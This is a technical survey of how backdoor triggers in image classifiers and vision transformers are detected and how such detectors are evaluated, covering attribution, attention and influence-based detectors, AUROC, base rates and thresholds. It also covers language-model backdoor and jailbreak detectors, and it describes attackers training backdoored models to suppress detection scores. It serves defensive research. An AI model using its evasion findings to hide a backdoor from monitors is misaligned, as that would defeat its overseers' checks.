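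Kiourti and colleagues also fitted the SVM to the activations of the last activation layer instead of attributions. It flagged 63.4% to 75.8% of triggered images and 70.1% to 100% of clean ones. On all four datasets, it flagged clean images more often than triggered ones. When fitted to attributions from the same layer, it flagged at least 99% of triggered images and about 70% of clean ones.

This result may come from the SVM's settings rather than from information that attributions contain and activations lack. Kiourti and colleagues used an SVM that measures the similarity of two inputs as exp(−0.2d²), where d is the distance between them. If two images differ by 0.5 in each of 512 activations, their similarity is less than one in a billion. Nearly every new image would then have almost no similarity to any trusted image, whether or not it had a trigger. Xian and colleagues got an AUROC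 of 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 patch by using the Mahalanobis distance on late activations, so activations can contain the information even when a particular detector fails to use it.

In these results, patches are easy to detect only under some conditions. MISA easily detects a small patch near the edge of the image when it uses fine-grained attributions and a suitable layer. With pixel attributions alone, it missed about a quarter of the 8×8 patches and almost a third of the central ones, even though the backdoors worked well.

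### Newer detectors and attention

SentiNet and MISA were built for convolutional networks, and later detectors use other signals as well. Lyons Keenan and colleagues use functional attribution, which measures how far trusted examples account for an output. For language models, *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) combines the gradient for each word or word fragment with the attention the model gives it. On a dataset of film reviews, the combined score separated clean from poisoned texts more sharply than either signal did alone.

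Attention is also useful for detecting patches in vision transformers. Each layer has several attention heads, which determine how much information each token takes from the others. The network computes its answer from a summary token, and each head assigns a weight to every image tile for that token. These weights are not strictly attributions, because they show where the information comes from and not how much it changes the answer. But the network computes them anyway, so using them takes almost no extra computation.

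Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DetectViT*, found that the heads normally look at different parts of a picture, but that nearly all of them turn to a patch trigger. Their overlap score is the average cosine similarity between the weights of each pair of heads, taken from the layer where it is highest. For triggers that cover the whole image, they use a different score. It starts with the entropy of each head's weights aᵢ:

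H = −Σ aᵢ log aᵢ

The entropy is 0 if a head puts all its weight on one tile and about 5.3 if it spreads its weight evenly over 196 tiles. A faint pattern over the whole image affects the heads unevenly, so DetectViT also measures how much the entropy varies between heads. DetectViT flags an image if either score is more than three standard deviations above the average for 128 clean images, which can come from an unrelated dataset.

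| Attack | Trigger | Caught by overlap alone | Caught by entropy alone | Caught by both together | False positive rate of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadViT | Patch | 100% | 80.35% | 100% | 1.58% |
| TrojViT | Several patches | 90.4% | 44.2% | 90.8% | 5.94% |
| BadCLIP | Patch | 100% | 89.52% | 100% | 0.17% |
| BadVision | Faint pattern over the whole image | 0% | 96% | 96% | 3.0% |

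The overlap score alone would have looked almost perfect in a test with only BadViT and BadCLIP, yet it detected none of the BadVision images. The attackers had also optimized their patches, which made the test easier than it would be with a plain white square. BadViT's patch was designed to attract attention.

If the scores were normally distributed and the 128 images were representative, the threshold would wrongly flag about 0.13% of clean images on each score, and at most about 0.27% on the two combined. The actual combined rate was below 0.27% for BadCLIP but above it for the other three attacks. It reached 20.33% for TrojViT when Huang and colleagues set the threshold with 64 photographs of food.

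Huang and colleagues then trained backdoored models to keep the scores low. They call the two signals "unavoidable fingerprints" of a backdoor, because hiding them damaged the attack or the model. Suppressing both scores cut BadCLIP's attack success rate from 99.99% to 14.93% and BadViT's clean accuracy from 83.04% to 40.66%. But "unavoidable" is too strong, because when they suppressed only the entropy score in BadVision, the attack still worked 35% of the time and DetectViT caught none of the triggered images.

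An earlier detector from the same group, *BackdoorIDS* (2026), gradually masks the image and checks for a sudden change in the network's internal representation when the trigger stops working. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, it detected 93.24% of BadCLIP images but only 5% of TrojViT images. TrojViT puts its backdoor in the final classifier and leaves the rest of the network unchanged, so the representations that BackdoorIDS examines contain no backdoor. The attention weights that DetectViT uses come from the same unchanged part of the network, but it still detected 90.8% of these images. It must have been responding to how the patches attract attention in a normal network, not to the backdoor.

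## Scoring by comparison with trusted examples

Activation and attribution detectors keep the network's weights fixed. Lyons Keenan and colleagues' detector changes the weights slightly, many times, and records how each change affects the network's confidence in its original answers. If two images rely on the same features, a change that damages those features should reduce the network's confidence on both. An image with a patch trigger relies on the patch, so the network's confidence on it should rise and fall at different times than on ordinary images.

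### Losses that rise and fall together

The detector measures confidence by the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to a label. It is close to 0 when the network is sure of that label. The correct label of a new image is unknown, so the detector uses the label that the unaltered network chose. Here are some invented losses for three settings of the weights:

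| Image | Network's label | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Correlation with trusted airplane | Correlation with trusted dog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted airplane | airplane | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | – | – |
| Trusted dog | dog | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | – | – |
| New airplane | airplane | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.87 | 0 |
| New dog with patch | airplane | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.87 |

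The last two columns give the Pearson correlation between two lists of losses a and b:

ρ(a, b) = Σ(aₜ − ā)(bₜ − b̄) / √(Σ(aₜ − ā)² · Σ(bₜ − b̄)²)

The new airplane's losses differ from their average by −0.1, 0.2 and −0.1, and the trusted airplane's by −0.1, 0.1 and 0. The products of the paired differences add up to 0.03, and dividing that by √(0.06 × 0.02) gives 0.87.

The simplest score is an image's average correlation with all the trusted images, and the detector flags images with low scores. The new airplane gets 0.43 and the patched dog −0.43. But there is no reason for an airplane's losses to follow a dog's, so the class-clustered version averages the correlations within each class and keeps the highest average:

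score(x) = max over classes c of [average of ρ(x, z) over trusted images z in class c]

This gives the new airplane a score of 0.87 and the patched dog a score of 0. In practice, three settings are far too few, because unrelated losses can easily line up by chance. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used 1,750 settings, though they found performance was already stable at about 250.

A third version replaces the Pearson correlation with the concordance correlation coefficient:

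CCC = 2σ₁₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)

where σ₁₂ is the covariance of the two lists, and the other terms are their variances and means. Suppose a triggered image had losses of 1, 3 and 2, exactly ten times those of the trusted airplane. Its Pearson correlation with the airplane would be a perfect 1, but its concordance would be only 0.03. This is useful because triggered images tend to have higher and more variable losses when the weights change. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest that a backdoor is more fragile than the features a network uses for natural images.

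### Choosing the changes to the weights

Purely random changes would soon ruin the network, so the detector draws its settings with a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Starting from the trained weights w*, each step is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (ε/2) · [(nβ/m) · Σ∇ℓ(wₜ) + γ(wₜ − w*)] + noise

The sum is over a batch of m normal images taken from a set of n, and the term containing it pulls the weights towards values that work well on those images. The term with γ pulls them back towards w*, while the noise, with variance ε, keeps them moving. In a direction where the loss hardly changes, only the γ term limits the movement, to a standard deviation of about 1/√γ. Lyons Keenan and colleagues set γ to 10,000, which makes this about 0.01 per weight. The images used for sampling are separate from the trusted images used for the comparison.

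The method comes from research on which training examples shaped a prediction. A classical influence function estimates how the loss on one image would change if another image counted slightly more in training. The calculation requires the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and for neural networks this inverse generally doesn't exist. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace it with a covariance:

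influence of image i on image j = −Cov(ℓᵢ(w), ℓⱼ(w))

The covariance between the losses on images i and j is taken over weight settings near w*. Counting image i more heavily favours settings with a low loss on i. If those settings also have a low loss on j, the loss on j falls too. Kreer and colleagues also use the correlation, because images with highly variable losses can dominate the raw covariance. Lyons Keenan and colleagues kept this calculation but replaced the training images with trusted ones and the true label with the network's own answer.

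### Why a backdoor might use different directions

Lyons Keenan and colleagues also offer a geometric argument for why the method should work. Think of the total loss on the trusted images as a surface over all possible weight settings. In a sharp direction, the surface curves steeply, and a small change to the weights damages clean predictions. In a flat direction, the weights can change a lot without affecting clean predictions. If gᵢ and hᵢ are the gradients of two images' losses along direction i, and λᵢ is the curvature there, then approximately

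Cov ≈ Σᵢ gᵢhᵢ / (βλᵢ + γ)

A backdoor that depended on sharp directions would disrupt predictions on clean images, which would probably show up in an ordinary accuracy test. A backdoor that leaves clean accuracy intact should therefore depend mostly on flat directions. If clean images have gradients only in sharp directions and triggered images only in flat ones, every product gᵢhᵢ has a zero factor, so the covariance is zero.

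Real networks won't separate the two so cleanly. A dog image with the trigger and a real airplane image both get the label "airplane", so changing the final layer's general preference for that label affects both losses in the same way. The argument also depends on the gradients of triggered images lying in the same place as the backdoor's weights, which may not be the case. The approximation requires an invertible Hessian, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues present it as intuition for real networks and not as a proof.

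One test of the idea used a network small enough to compute the whole Hessian. The network had about 12,500 weights and classified handwritten digits shrunk to 14×14 pixels. It was trained on clean data, then given a backdoor whose trigger was a random noise pattern blended into the whole image at 20% opacity. The test used 50 trusted, 50 clean and 50 triggered images. The same class was the actual label of the trusted and clean images and the target label of the triggered ones.

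The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the gradient energy (the squared length of the gradient) for the clean images, while reaching 90% for the triggered images took the 1,605 sharpest. The weight change that created the backdoor was also mostly in flatter directions. But 1,605 is only about 13% of all the directions, so "flat" here means less sharp than the directions that clean images use.

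Lyons Keenan and colleagues derive a quantity that must exceed 1 for detection to work, and in this network it was 1.15. The quantity is the square of the ratio of the clean-trusted correlation to the triggered-trusted correlation, so the clean correlation would be only about 7% higher. This calculation assumes that all the gradients have the same sign along each direction, which makes triggered images look as normal as possible. Along the sharp directions, however, clean and trusted gradients usually agreed in sign, while triggered and trusted gradients agreed about half the time. Agreement in sign may therefore matter more in this network than the division into sharp and flat directions.

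The result may not carry over to patches, because the toy trigger covered the whole image. Wu and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss on triggered images in an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network and found that it varied widely between triggers. The loss was very sharp for the BadNets patch, but flatter than on clean images for TrojanNN, which also uses a localized trigger. This doesn't contradict the theory, which concerns the loss on trusted images, but it suggests that results for one kind of trigger are a poor guide to results for another. A sharp loss on triggered images might help the concordance version, since small changes to the weights would then raise that loss a lot.

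### The Defense Effectiveness Rating

Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared their detector with methods that repair the network, which have no anomaly score and so no AUROC. For this comparison they used the DER, a rating introduced in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023). The rating starts at 0.5, rises by half of any fall in the attack success rate and drops by half of any fall in clean accuracy. A defence that changes neither stays at 0.5, and one that reduces clean accuracy by more than it reduces attack success scores below 0.5. When Zhu, Wei and colleagues applied Neural Cleanse, a repair method that first searches for a trigger, to a network with a low-frequency trigger, clean accuracy stayed at 93.01% and attack success at 99.06%, so the rating was exactly 0.5.

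To rate a detector, Lyons Keenan and colleagues count every flagged image as mishandled. Flagging a triggered image reduces the attack success rate, and flagging a correctly classified clean image reduces clean accuracy. If the detector flags a share T of the successful triggered images and a share F of the correctly classified clean ones, the rating is

DER = (sT − cF + 1) / 2

where s is the attack success rate and c the clean accuracy before the defence. When both are close to 1, this is just the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. A detector that catches 95% of triggered images but also flags 9.4% of clean ones would get 0.928, so a good rating can go with many false alarms.

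A high rating is also easier to get when the classifier is poor. In the 2023 tests by Zhu and colleagues, a Tiny-ImageNet network with the BadNets patch had a clean accuracy of 56.12% and an attack success rate of 99.90%. A detector that rejected every image would get 0.72 on this network by the formula above. Lyons Keenan and colleagues report a rating of 0.500 for one of their own scores on that dataset, so they apparently did not consider such extreme thresholds.

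The rating also has a smaller bias against repairs. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) found in *TARE* that BackdoorBench's settings leave the networks for some attacks under-trained, including the network for WaNet, an attack that warps the image. Three repair methods raised that network's clean accuracy by about 3 points on average because they trained it further. The rating counts this gain as zero, which makes a repair's score about 0.015 lower than it would be if the gain counted. Detectors are unaffected because they can't gain accuracy this way.

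### Results on images

The comparison used 25 attack-dataset combinations from BackdoorBench, excluding BadNets, all with an 18-layer network and a 5% poisoning rate. For each detector, Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest rating on the test images. STRIP, which checks whether a prediction stays the same when the input is blended with clean images, was the best overall of the seven existing defences.

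| Dataset | Mean correlation | Class-clustered correlation | Class-clustered concordance | STRIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.780 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.873 |
| GTSRB | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.824 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.863 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 | 0.833 |

In the main result, class-clustered concordance scored 0.928 and STRIP scored 0.833. The class-clustered version was the best of the three overall but came first on only one dataset, and a user would have to choose a version without seeing these results. An offline method, which also compares the test images with one another, scored 0.972. It probably benefits because triggered images share a mechanism and so form their own group.

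On TrojanNN, the one attack here with a localized trigger, the new detector has no clear advantage:

| Dataset | Class-clustered correlation | Class-clustered concordance | STRIP | Anti-backdoor learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.994 | 0.984 | 0.975 | 0.124 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.979 | 0.965 | 0.988 | 0.828 |
| GTSRB | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.924 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.906 | 0.981 | 0.995 | 0.944 |

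On CIFAR-10, the class-clustered correlation beats STRIP by 0.994 to 0.975, but STRIP is ahead on the other three datasets. Across all four, STRIP averages 0.99 and class-clustered concordance 0.98. Without TrojanNN, STRIP averages 0.80 over the remaining 21 combinations and the new detector averages 0.92, so the new detector's lead comes entirely from triggers that alter the whole image. STRIP scored only 0.500 against WaNet on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, probably because blending two pictures destroys a subtle warp but leaves a strong local pattern recognizable.

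The 0.124 for anti-backdoor learning means that clean accuracy fell by at least 75 percentage points. This method trains on the poisoned data, picks out images that the network learns suspiciously fast, and makes the network unlearn them. It can pick the wrong images: in one of Wu and colleagues' tests at 5% poisoning, with another localized trigger, all 500 it picked were clean. Xu and colleagues found that it also ruined 41 of 50 networks trained with at most ten poisoned images. Zhu, Wei and colleagues reported a score of 0.886 for it against a trojan trigger on CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning, so the 0.124 reflects the method's instability more than the difficulty of the trigger.

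At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the best online version of the new detector averaged 0.63 and the best existing defence 0.59. The offline method reached 0.70. Weak backdoors limit all these scores, since even a perfect defence can't score above (1 + s)/2, where s is the attack success rate. The offline score therefore implies an average attack success rate of at least 40%.

A low correlation can have causes other than a backdoor. On a CIFAR-10 network without a backdoor, the offline method separated clean images from adversarial examples made with a standard attack, with an AUROC of 0.982. With a modified loss, the detector could also recognize images from unfamiliar datasets. On the harder CIFAR-10 version of that test, however, it scored 0.865, while a simple nearest-neighbour method scored 0.906.

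### Computation and trust

The detector has to run every image through every altered network. With 2,000 settings, Lyons Keenan and colleagues processed 12,000 images in about 25 minutes on an H100 graphics card, or 120 milliseconds per image, compared with 3 milliseconds for STRIP. Using 250 settings would reduce this to about 15 milliseconds. These times depend on reusing each altered network for thousands of images. If images arrive one at a time, the operator must either sample the altered networks again for each image or store them. An 18-layer network has about 11 million weights, so 250 copies would need about 11 gigabytes. Lyons Keenan and colleagues propose first running an activation detector that needs less compute, then using theirs only on the images it flags.

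The user also has to choose γ and β. Kreer and colleagues say there is no rigorous way to choose them, and that the sampling itself may be biased. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used the same values for all their image tests. On one CIFAR-10 network with a blended trigger, they found that every version worked well across a wide range of values with γ above 1,000.

The trusted set can be small. On that network, the class-clustered version reached an AUROC of 0.988 with 50 trusted images. But the network must process these images normally, and correct labels don't guarantee that. If the target class is "airplane", the trigger can cause the network to label an airplane image containing it correctly, so someone checking labels would accept the image.

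Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested this by contaminating the trusted set. When 5% of it carried the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC of the mean correlation fell from 0.984 to 0.931, and the AUROC of the class-clustered version fell from 0.997 to 0.878. The class-clustered version may drop more because the contaminated images can collect in one class. If the network classifies all of them as airplanes, 125 contaminated images among 2,500 would make up about a third of the trusted airplanes, and new triggered images would correlate with them. Contamination with a different trigger had almost no effect.

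## Reading a near-perfect score

Many detectors get an AUROC close to 1 on a simple patch trigger, including some that do badly on other triggers. Xian and colleagues tested four detectors on 18-layer CIFAR-10 networks:

| Trigger | STRIP | Plain distance from the mean | Mean absolute deviation | Mahalanobis distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets patch | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| TrojanNN patch | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
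| Blended picture | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| WaNet warp | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.93 |

The BadNets result is saturated, meaning the scores are so near the maximum that the test can't separate better detectors from worse ones. TrojanNN also has a localized trigger, but detectors' scores on it differ, so patch triggers don't always produce a tie.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top systems are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score observed. The paper reports high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 language model benchmarks. It doesn't treat saturation as bad in itself, because high scores on a valid test can mean that the systems have mastered the task. A detector with an AUROC of 1 may well have mastered detecting one white square in one network, but its usefulness in practice depends on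 things that AUROC doesn't measure.

### The size of the gap

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it reaches its maximum of 1.0 once every triggered image scores higher than every clean one. In the earlier example with 512 activations, shifting three of them by 10 standard deviations gave an AUROC of 1.0, so a shift of 20 would not raise it.

Suppose detector A gives clean images scores up to 0.2 and triggered images scores of 0.8 or more. Detector B gives clean images scores up to 0.49 and triggered images scores of 0.51 or more. Both have an AUROC of 1. But if a new camera raises all the scores by 0.03, a threshold of 0.5 still works perfectly for A, while B starts to flag some clean images.

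Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, propose a measure that separates such detectors. They plot the false positive rate and the miss rate against the threshold, from 0 to 1, and average the areas under the two curves. The first area equals the average clean score, and the second equals 1 minus the average triggered score, so

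AUTC = (average clean score + 1 − average triggered score) / 2

A lower AUTC is better. Detector A gets 0.1 and detector B gets 0.45, almost as bad as the 0.5 for random scores. However, AUTC depends on how the scores are scaled. A Mahalanobis distance has no upper limit, so someone has to decide how to convert it to a number between 0 and 1, and that decision changes the AUTC. A histogram of the raw scores shows the gap without any conversion.

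### What an AUROC of 0.99 guarantees

A high AUROC can also hide a detector that catches nothing at a low false positive rate. Suppose that a detector catches a share t of the triggered images at a false positive rate of α. Its AUROC is highest if it catches all the others as soon as the false positive rate rises above α, and even then it is at most 1 − α(1 − t). An AUROC of A therefore guarantees only that

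t ≥ 1 − (1 − A)/α

| AUROC | Guaranteed detection at 1% false positives | Guaranteed detection at 0.1% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 0% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 90% |

Rounding matters here. If a reported 1.0 is really 0.995, the guarantee at 1% false positives is only 50%.

Most detectors do better than the guarantee. If clean and triggered scores were both normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.99 would mean 83% detection at 1% false positives and 58% at 0.1%. But some results are close to the worst case. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that use a language model's internals to recognize jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around the model's safety training. For one type of jailbreak, a detector with an AUROC of 0.918 caught only 0.2% of the prompts at a threshold meant to give 5% false positives,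 compared with the more than 50% it would have caught if the scores had been normally distributed.

The scores for these jailbreaks were bunched just below the threshold. On another model, the same detector caught 11.4% of them at a 5.4% false positive rate and all of them at 7.6%. The scores for images that share a patch might bunch in the same way, because the same few features dominate all of them.

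### When triggers are rare

Experimenters usually test on similar numbers of clean and triggered images, but triggered images would probably be rare in use. Suppose that one image in 1,000 has a trigger, and that the detector has MISA's rates for 3×3 patches, 99.37% true positives and 12.08% false positives. Out of a million images:

- 1,000 are triggered, and the detector flags 994 of them.
- 999,000 are clean, and the detector flags 120,679 of them.

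Only 994 of the 121,673 alarms are correct, or about 0.8%. In a test with equal numbers of clean and triggered images, 89% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. The share of alarms that are correct is called precision. If π is the share of images with a trigger, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, then

precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

Half the alarms are correct when the two terms in the denominator are equal, which requires

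F = πT / (1 − π) = 0.001 × 0.9937 / 0.999 ≈ 0.1%

This is about 120 times lower than MISA's rate. For nine alarms in ten to be correct, F would have to be about 0.011%.

When triggers are this rare, a lower false positive rate can be worth missing many of them. With pixel attributions alone, MISA missed about ten times as many of the 3×3 patches as the full version did, but its false positive rate of 2.92% would give a precision of 3.1%, almost four times the full version's.

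*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists the base-rate fallacy, which here means ignoring how rare attacks are, among the common pitfalls of security research. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors of attacks or other anomalies in AI agents' actions. In test sets with both normal and anomalous cases, between 16% and 86% of the cases were anomalous, and no evaluation varied that share. One of their detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, but its precision would be 7.6% if 2% of sessions were attacked.

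Precision also depends on which normal cases are in the test. For the same detector at the same attack rate, precision was 11.7% with ordinary sessions and 3.9% with harmless sessions chosen to be hard to tell from attacks. A patch detector tested only on tidy photographs could likewise raise more false alarms on a street where signs have stickers and graffiti.

How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the alarm triggers. A precision of 0.8% is far too low if each alarm stops a car, but may be acceptable if an alarm only sends the image to a slower detector, which would then check 12% of the images instead of all of them. A false positive rate is easier to judge when converted into a number of alarms. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) does this for surveillance video at ten frames a second. Detectors trained and tested on the same dataset gave a median of 26,406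 false alarms an hour, or 73% of all frames, when set to catch 90% of anomalous frames. A false positive rate of 0.1% would give 36 an hour.

It takes many clean images to show that a detector has such a low false positive rate. If it raises no false alarms on n independent clean images, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 images. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors raised no false alarms on 825 normal sessions. Their upper bound on its false positive rate was 0.4%, so its precision at a 2% attack rate could be as low as 77%.

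### How many trials there really are

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested each CIFAR-10 network on 4,500 triggered images. If a detector caught all of them, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be about 0.07%, assuming the images were independent. With a probability p of missing each image, the chance of no misses would be (1 − p)⁴⁵⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once p is above 0.067%.

But this bound applies only to new images with the same patch in the same network. All 4,500 images share one trigger, one training run and one trusted set, so they are close to a single trial of whether the detector catches patch triggers in general. If another network represents the patch in a layer that the detector doesn't read, the detector could miss nearly every image.

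Kiourti and colleagues tested MISA and STRIP on hundreds of networks and report how much the detection rate varied between them. From the average rate p and the standard deviation σ, we can work out how many independent images would produce the same amount of variation:

n = p(1 − p) / σ²

| Detector and dataset | Networks | Average detection rate | Standard deviation between networks (points) | Equivalent independent images per network |
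| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MISA, MNIST | 108 | 90.8% | 23.8 | 1.5 |
| MISA, CIFAR-10 | 52 | 98.6% | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| MISA, GTSRB | 132 | 99.3% | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| MISA, Fashion MNIST | 84 | 97.6% | 4.1 | 14 |
| STRIP, CIFAR-10 | 52 | 87.8% | 24.1 | 1.8 |
| STRIP, GTSRB | 132 | 26.2% | 37.4 | 1.4 |

With 4,500 independent images per network, the standard deviation in the first row would be 0.4 points instead of 23.8. Some of the variation comes from the mixture of triggers, which included photo filters and patterns covering the whole image. On 33 networks with patches of varying pattern and position, MISA's standard deviation was at most 1.8 points on any dataset. But STRIP's was 26.9 points on the 12 traffic-sign networks of this kind, so stable results from one detector don't mean another will be stable on similar networks.

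Published results can also disagree about the same attack, so a single result can be misleading. Xian and colleagues report that STRIP detects TrojanNN at about chance, with AUROCs of 0.55 on CIFAR-10 and 0.50 on GTSRB. Lyons Keenan and colleagues report defense effectiveness ratings of 0.975 and 1.000 for STRIP on the same attack and datasets, which would require an AUROC of at least about 0.94. The two teams used different trained networks, and their triggers and STRIP settings may have differed too.

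The choice of trusted examples adds more variation. Tehabsim and colleagues kept the test prompts fixed and redrew only these examples for one jailbreak detector. On one model, its detection rate for one type of jailbreak ranged from 0% to 100%. They also ran the detector's full published evaluation with 50 random seeds for each of four models. The seed configured in the published code gave the best average AUROC on three models and the second best on the fourth. They draw no conclusion about the developers' choice of seed, but the results show that a single published run can be unrepresentative.

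The number of trials we count can determine whether a benchmark is classed as saturated. Akhtar and colleagues divide the difference between two top scores by its standard error to get R, then compute a saturation index of exp(−R²). Suppose that two detectors catch 99.5% and 99.0% of 4,500 triggered images. If all the images count as independent, R is 2.75 and the index is 0.0005, so the detectors are easy to distinguish. But by default, Akhtar and colleagues set the number of trials to the square root of the test size, which is 67 here. R is then 0.34 and the index is 0.89, which they class as high saturation. The square root is a compromise to stop very large test sets from dominating, but even 67 may be too many for a test of one patch in one network.

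The remedy is to train more networks. If a detector works on 10 out of 10 independently trained networks, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still 26%. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 networks without a failure. Li and colleagues needed 20 minutes per network for CIFAR-10, so training 59 would take about 20 hours on one graphics card.

### Choosing a threshold without triggered images

Lyons Keenan and colleagues picked the threshold with the best defense effectiveness rating for each detector, which they could do only because they knew which test images had a trigger. Nobody knows that when a detector is in use, and the best threshold for one trigger can work badly for another.

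Suppose that clean scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that a weak trigger raises them by 2 and that a strong one raises them by 6. If the attack success rate and clean accuracy are both 100%, the ratings are:

| Trigger | How the threshold was chosen | Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | Best on test data | 1.00 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 0.841 |
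| Weak | 5% false positives on trusted images | 1.64 | 63.9% | 5.0% | 0.794 |
| Strong | Best on test data | 3.00 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.999 |
| Strong | 5% false positives on trusted images | 1.64 | 100% | 5.0% | 0.975 |

A user would need to know which kind of trigger to expect before setting the threshold to 1 for weak triggers or 3 for strong ones. With a threshold of 3, the detector would catch only 16% of images with the weak trigger.

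Lyons Keenan and colleagues gave STRIP the same advantage, so their comparison with it is reasonably fair. But their figures for the methods that repair a network came from BackdoorBench's default settings, without tuning on the test data, so the detectors' lead over those methods is probably somewhat too large. Tuning on test data is common in anomaly detection. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026), which tests detectors on industrial systems, also reports the best result over all thresholds on the test data and openly calls this an "oracle, field-standard threshold".

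Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend setting one threshold in advance, using normal data or a separate set of anomalies, and keeping it for every test. They tried this with a detector of unfamiliar images on a CIFAR-10 network. On pictures of house numbers, the detector had an error rate of 18.5% with a threshold chosen using the test data, but it missed 50.9% of the house numbers with a threshold set to flag 5% of normal images.

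Lyons Keenan and colleagues also suggest that users could set the threshold to give 5% false positives on trusted images. But if one image in 1,000 has a trigger, even a detector that caught every triggered image would have a precision of only 2% at that threshold. The rule that Xian and colleagues propose would need about 1.8 million trusted images to guarantee a false positive rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence.

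A simpler rule, which needs far fewer trusted images, sets the threshold at the highest score among n of them. The false positive rate can then exceed α only if all n scores fall below the level that a share α of clean images exceed, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. For α = 0.1%, this probability drops to 5% at about 3,000 images. With 1,000 trusted images, the rule gives 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.3%. But one odd trusted image can raise the threshold so far that the detector misses many triggers.

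Every rule of this kind assumes that future clean images resemble the trusted ones. When Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for 5% false positives on a curated set of instructions, one detector wrongly flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of real users' prompts, depending on the model. Setting the threshold on real prompts brought the false positive rate back to about 5% but sharply reduced detection of some types of jailbreak.

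### A reporting template

The table below lists what a report on a patch-trigger test should include, with invented results as an example. The experimenter should compute the confidence interval for the average over networks by resampling whole networks, because resampling single images would treat each image as an independent trial.

| Item | What to report | Invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
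| Networks and triggers | The number of each, and every network's attack success rate | 20 networks for each of 3 patches; success rates of 91% to 99% |
| Score distributions | Histograms of clean and triggered scores for each network, on the same axis | Scores overlap in 9 of 60 networks |
| Threshold | The rule and the data used, fixed before scoring any triggered image | Highest score among 3,000 trusted images |
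| False positives | The rate on separate clean images, and where those images came from | 3 of 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images (0.06%) |
| Detection | True positive rates at target false positive rates of 5%, 1% and 0.1% | Medians of 100%, 99% and 93% |
| Variation | The worst network for each trigger, and results with redrawn trusted sets | Worst network at 0.1%: 41%; with other trusted sets: 35% to 52% |
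| Precision | The share of correct alarms at several trigger rates | 94% at 1 in 100; 61% at 1 in 1,000 |

Akhtar and colleagues also advise benchmark designers to decide in advance when to revise or retire a test. For patch triggers, a sensible rule would be to stop using a patch to rank detectors once plain distance from the mean matches the best detector at a 0.1% false positive rate across all the networks.

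## Testing whether the detector sees the patch or the backdoor

Even a detector that finds every triggered image at a threshold fixed in advance may have found nothing but white squares. A triggered image differs from a clean one in its pixels, in the label the model gives it, and in how the model arrives at that label. Any of these differences can produce a high AUROC. Four controls help to separate them:

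| Control | Explanation it tests | Closest version among the studies cited here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score patched images in a clean control model | The detector responds to the patch itself | Accuracy and activations of honest networks; for patch detectors' scores, still a proposal |
| Add harmless patches to test images and to the trusted set | The detector responds to anything new in the picture | Unfamiliar names in language-model prompts; for patches, mostly a proposal |
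| Run detectors that use only pixels or only outputs | The test can be passed without the model's internals | Researchers have run both kinds |
| Compare images with the same predicted label | The detector responds to the label | Researchers have run this for patches and for language models |

### A network without the backdoor

For this control, the experimenter trains a clean control model, refits the detector to that model's responses to the trusted images, and scores the same clean and patched pictures again. Refitting is necessary because separately trained networks have different activations. Here are invented AUROCs for two detectors, X and Y:

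| Comparison (invented results) | Detector X | Detector Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backdoored model: triggered against clean images | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Clean control model: the same images | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Backdoored model: harmless patches against clean images | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| Backdoored model: triggered against clean images with the same predicted label | 0.99 | 0.98 |

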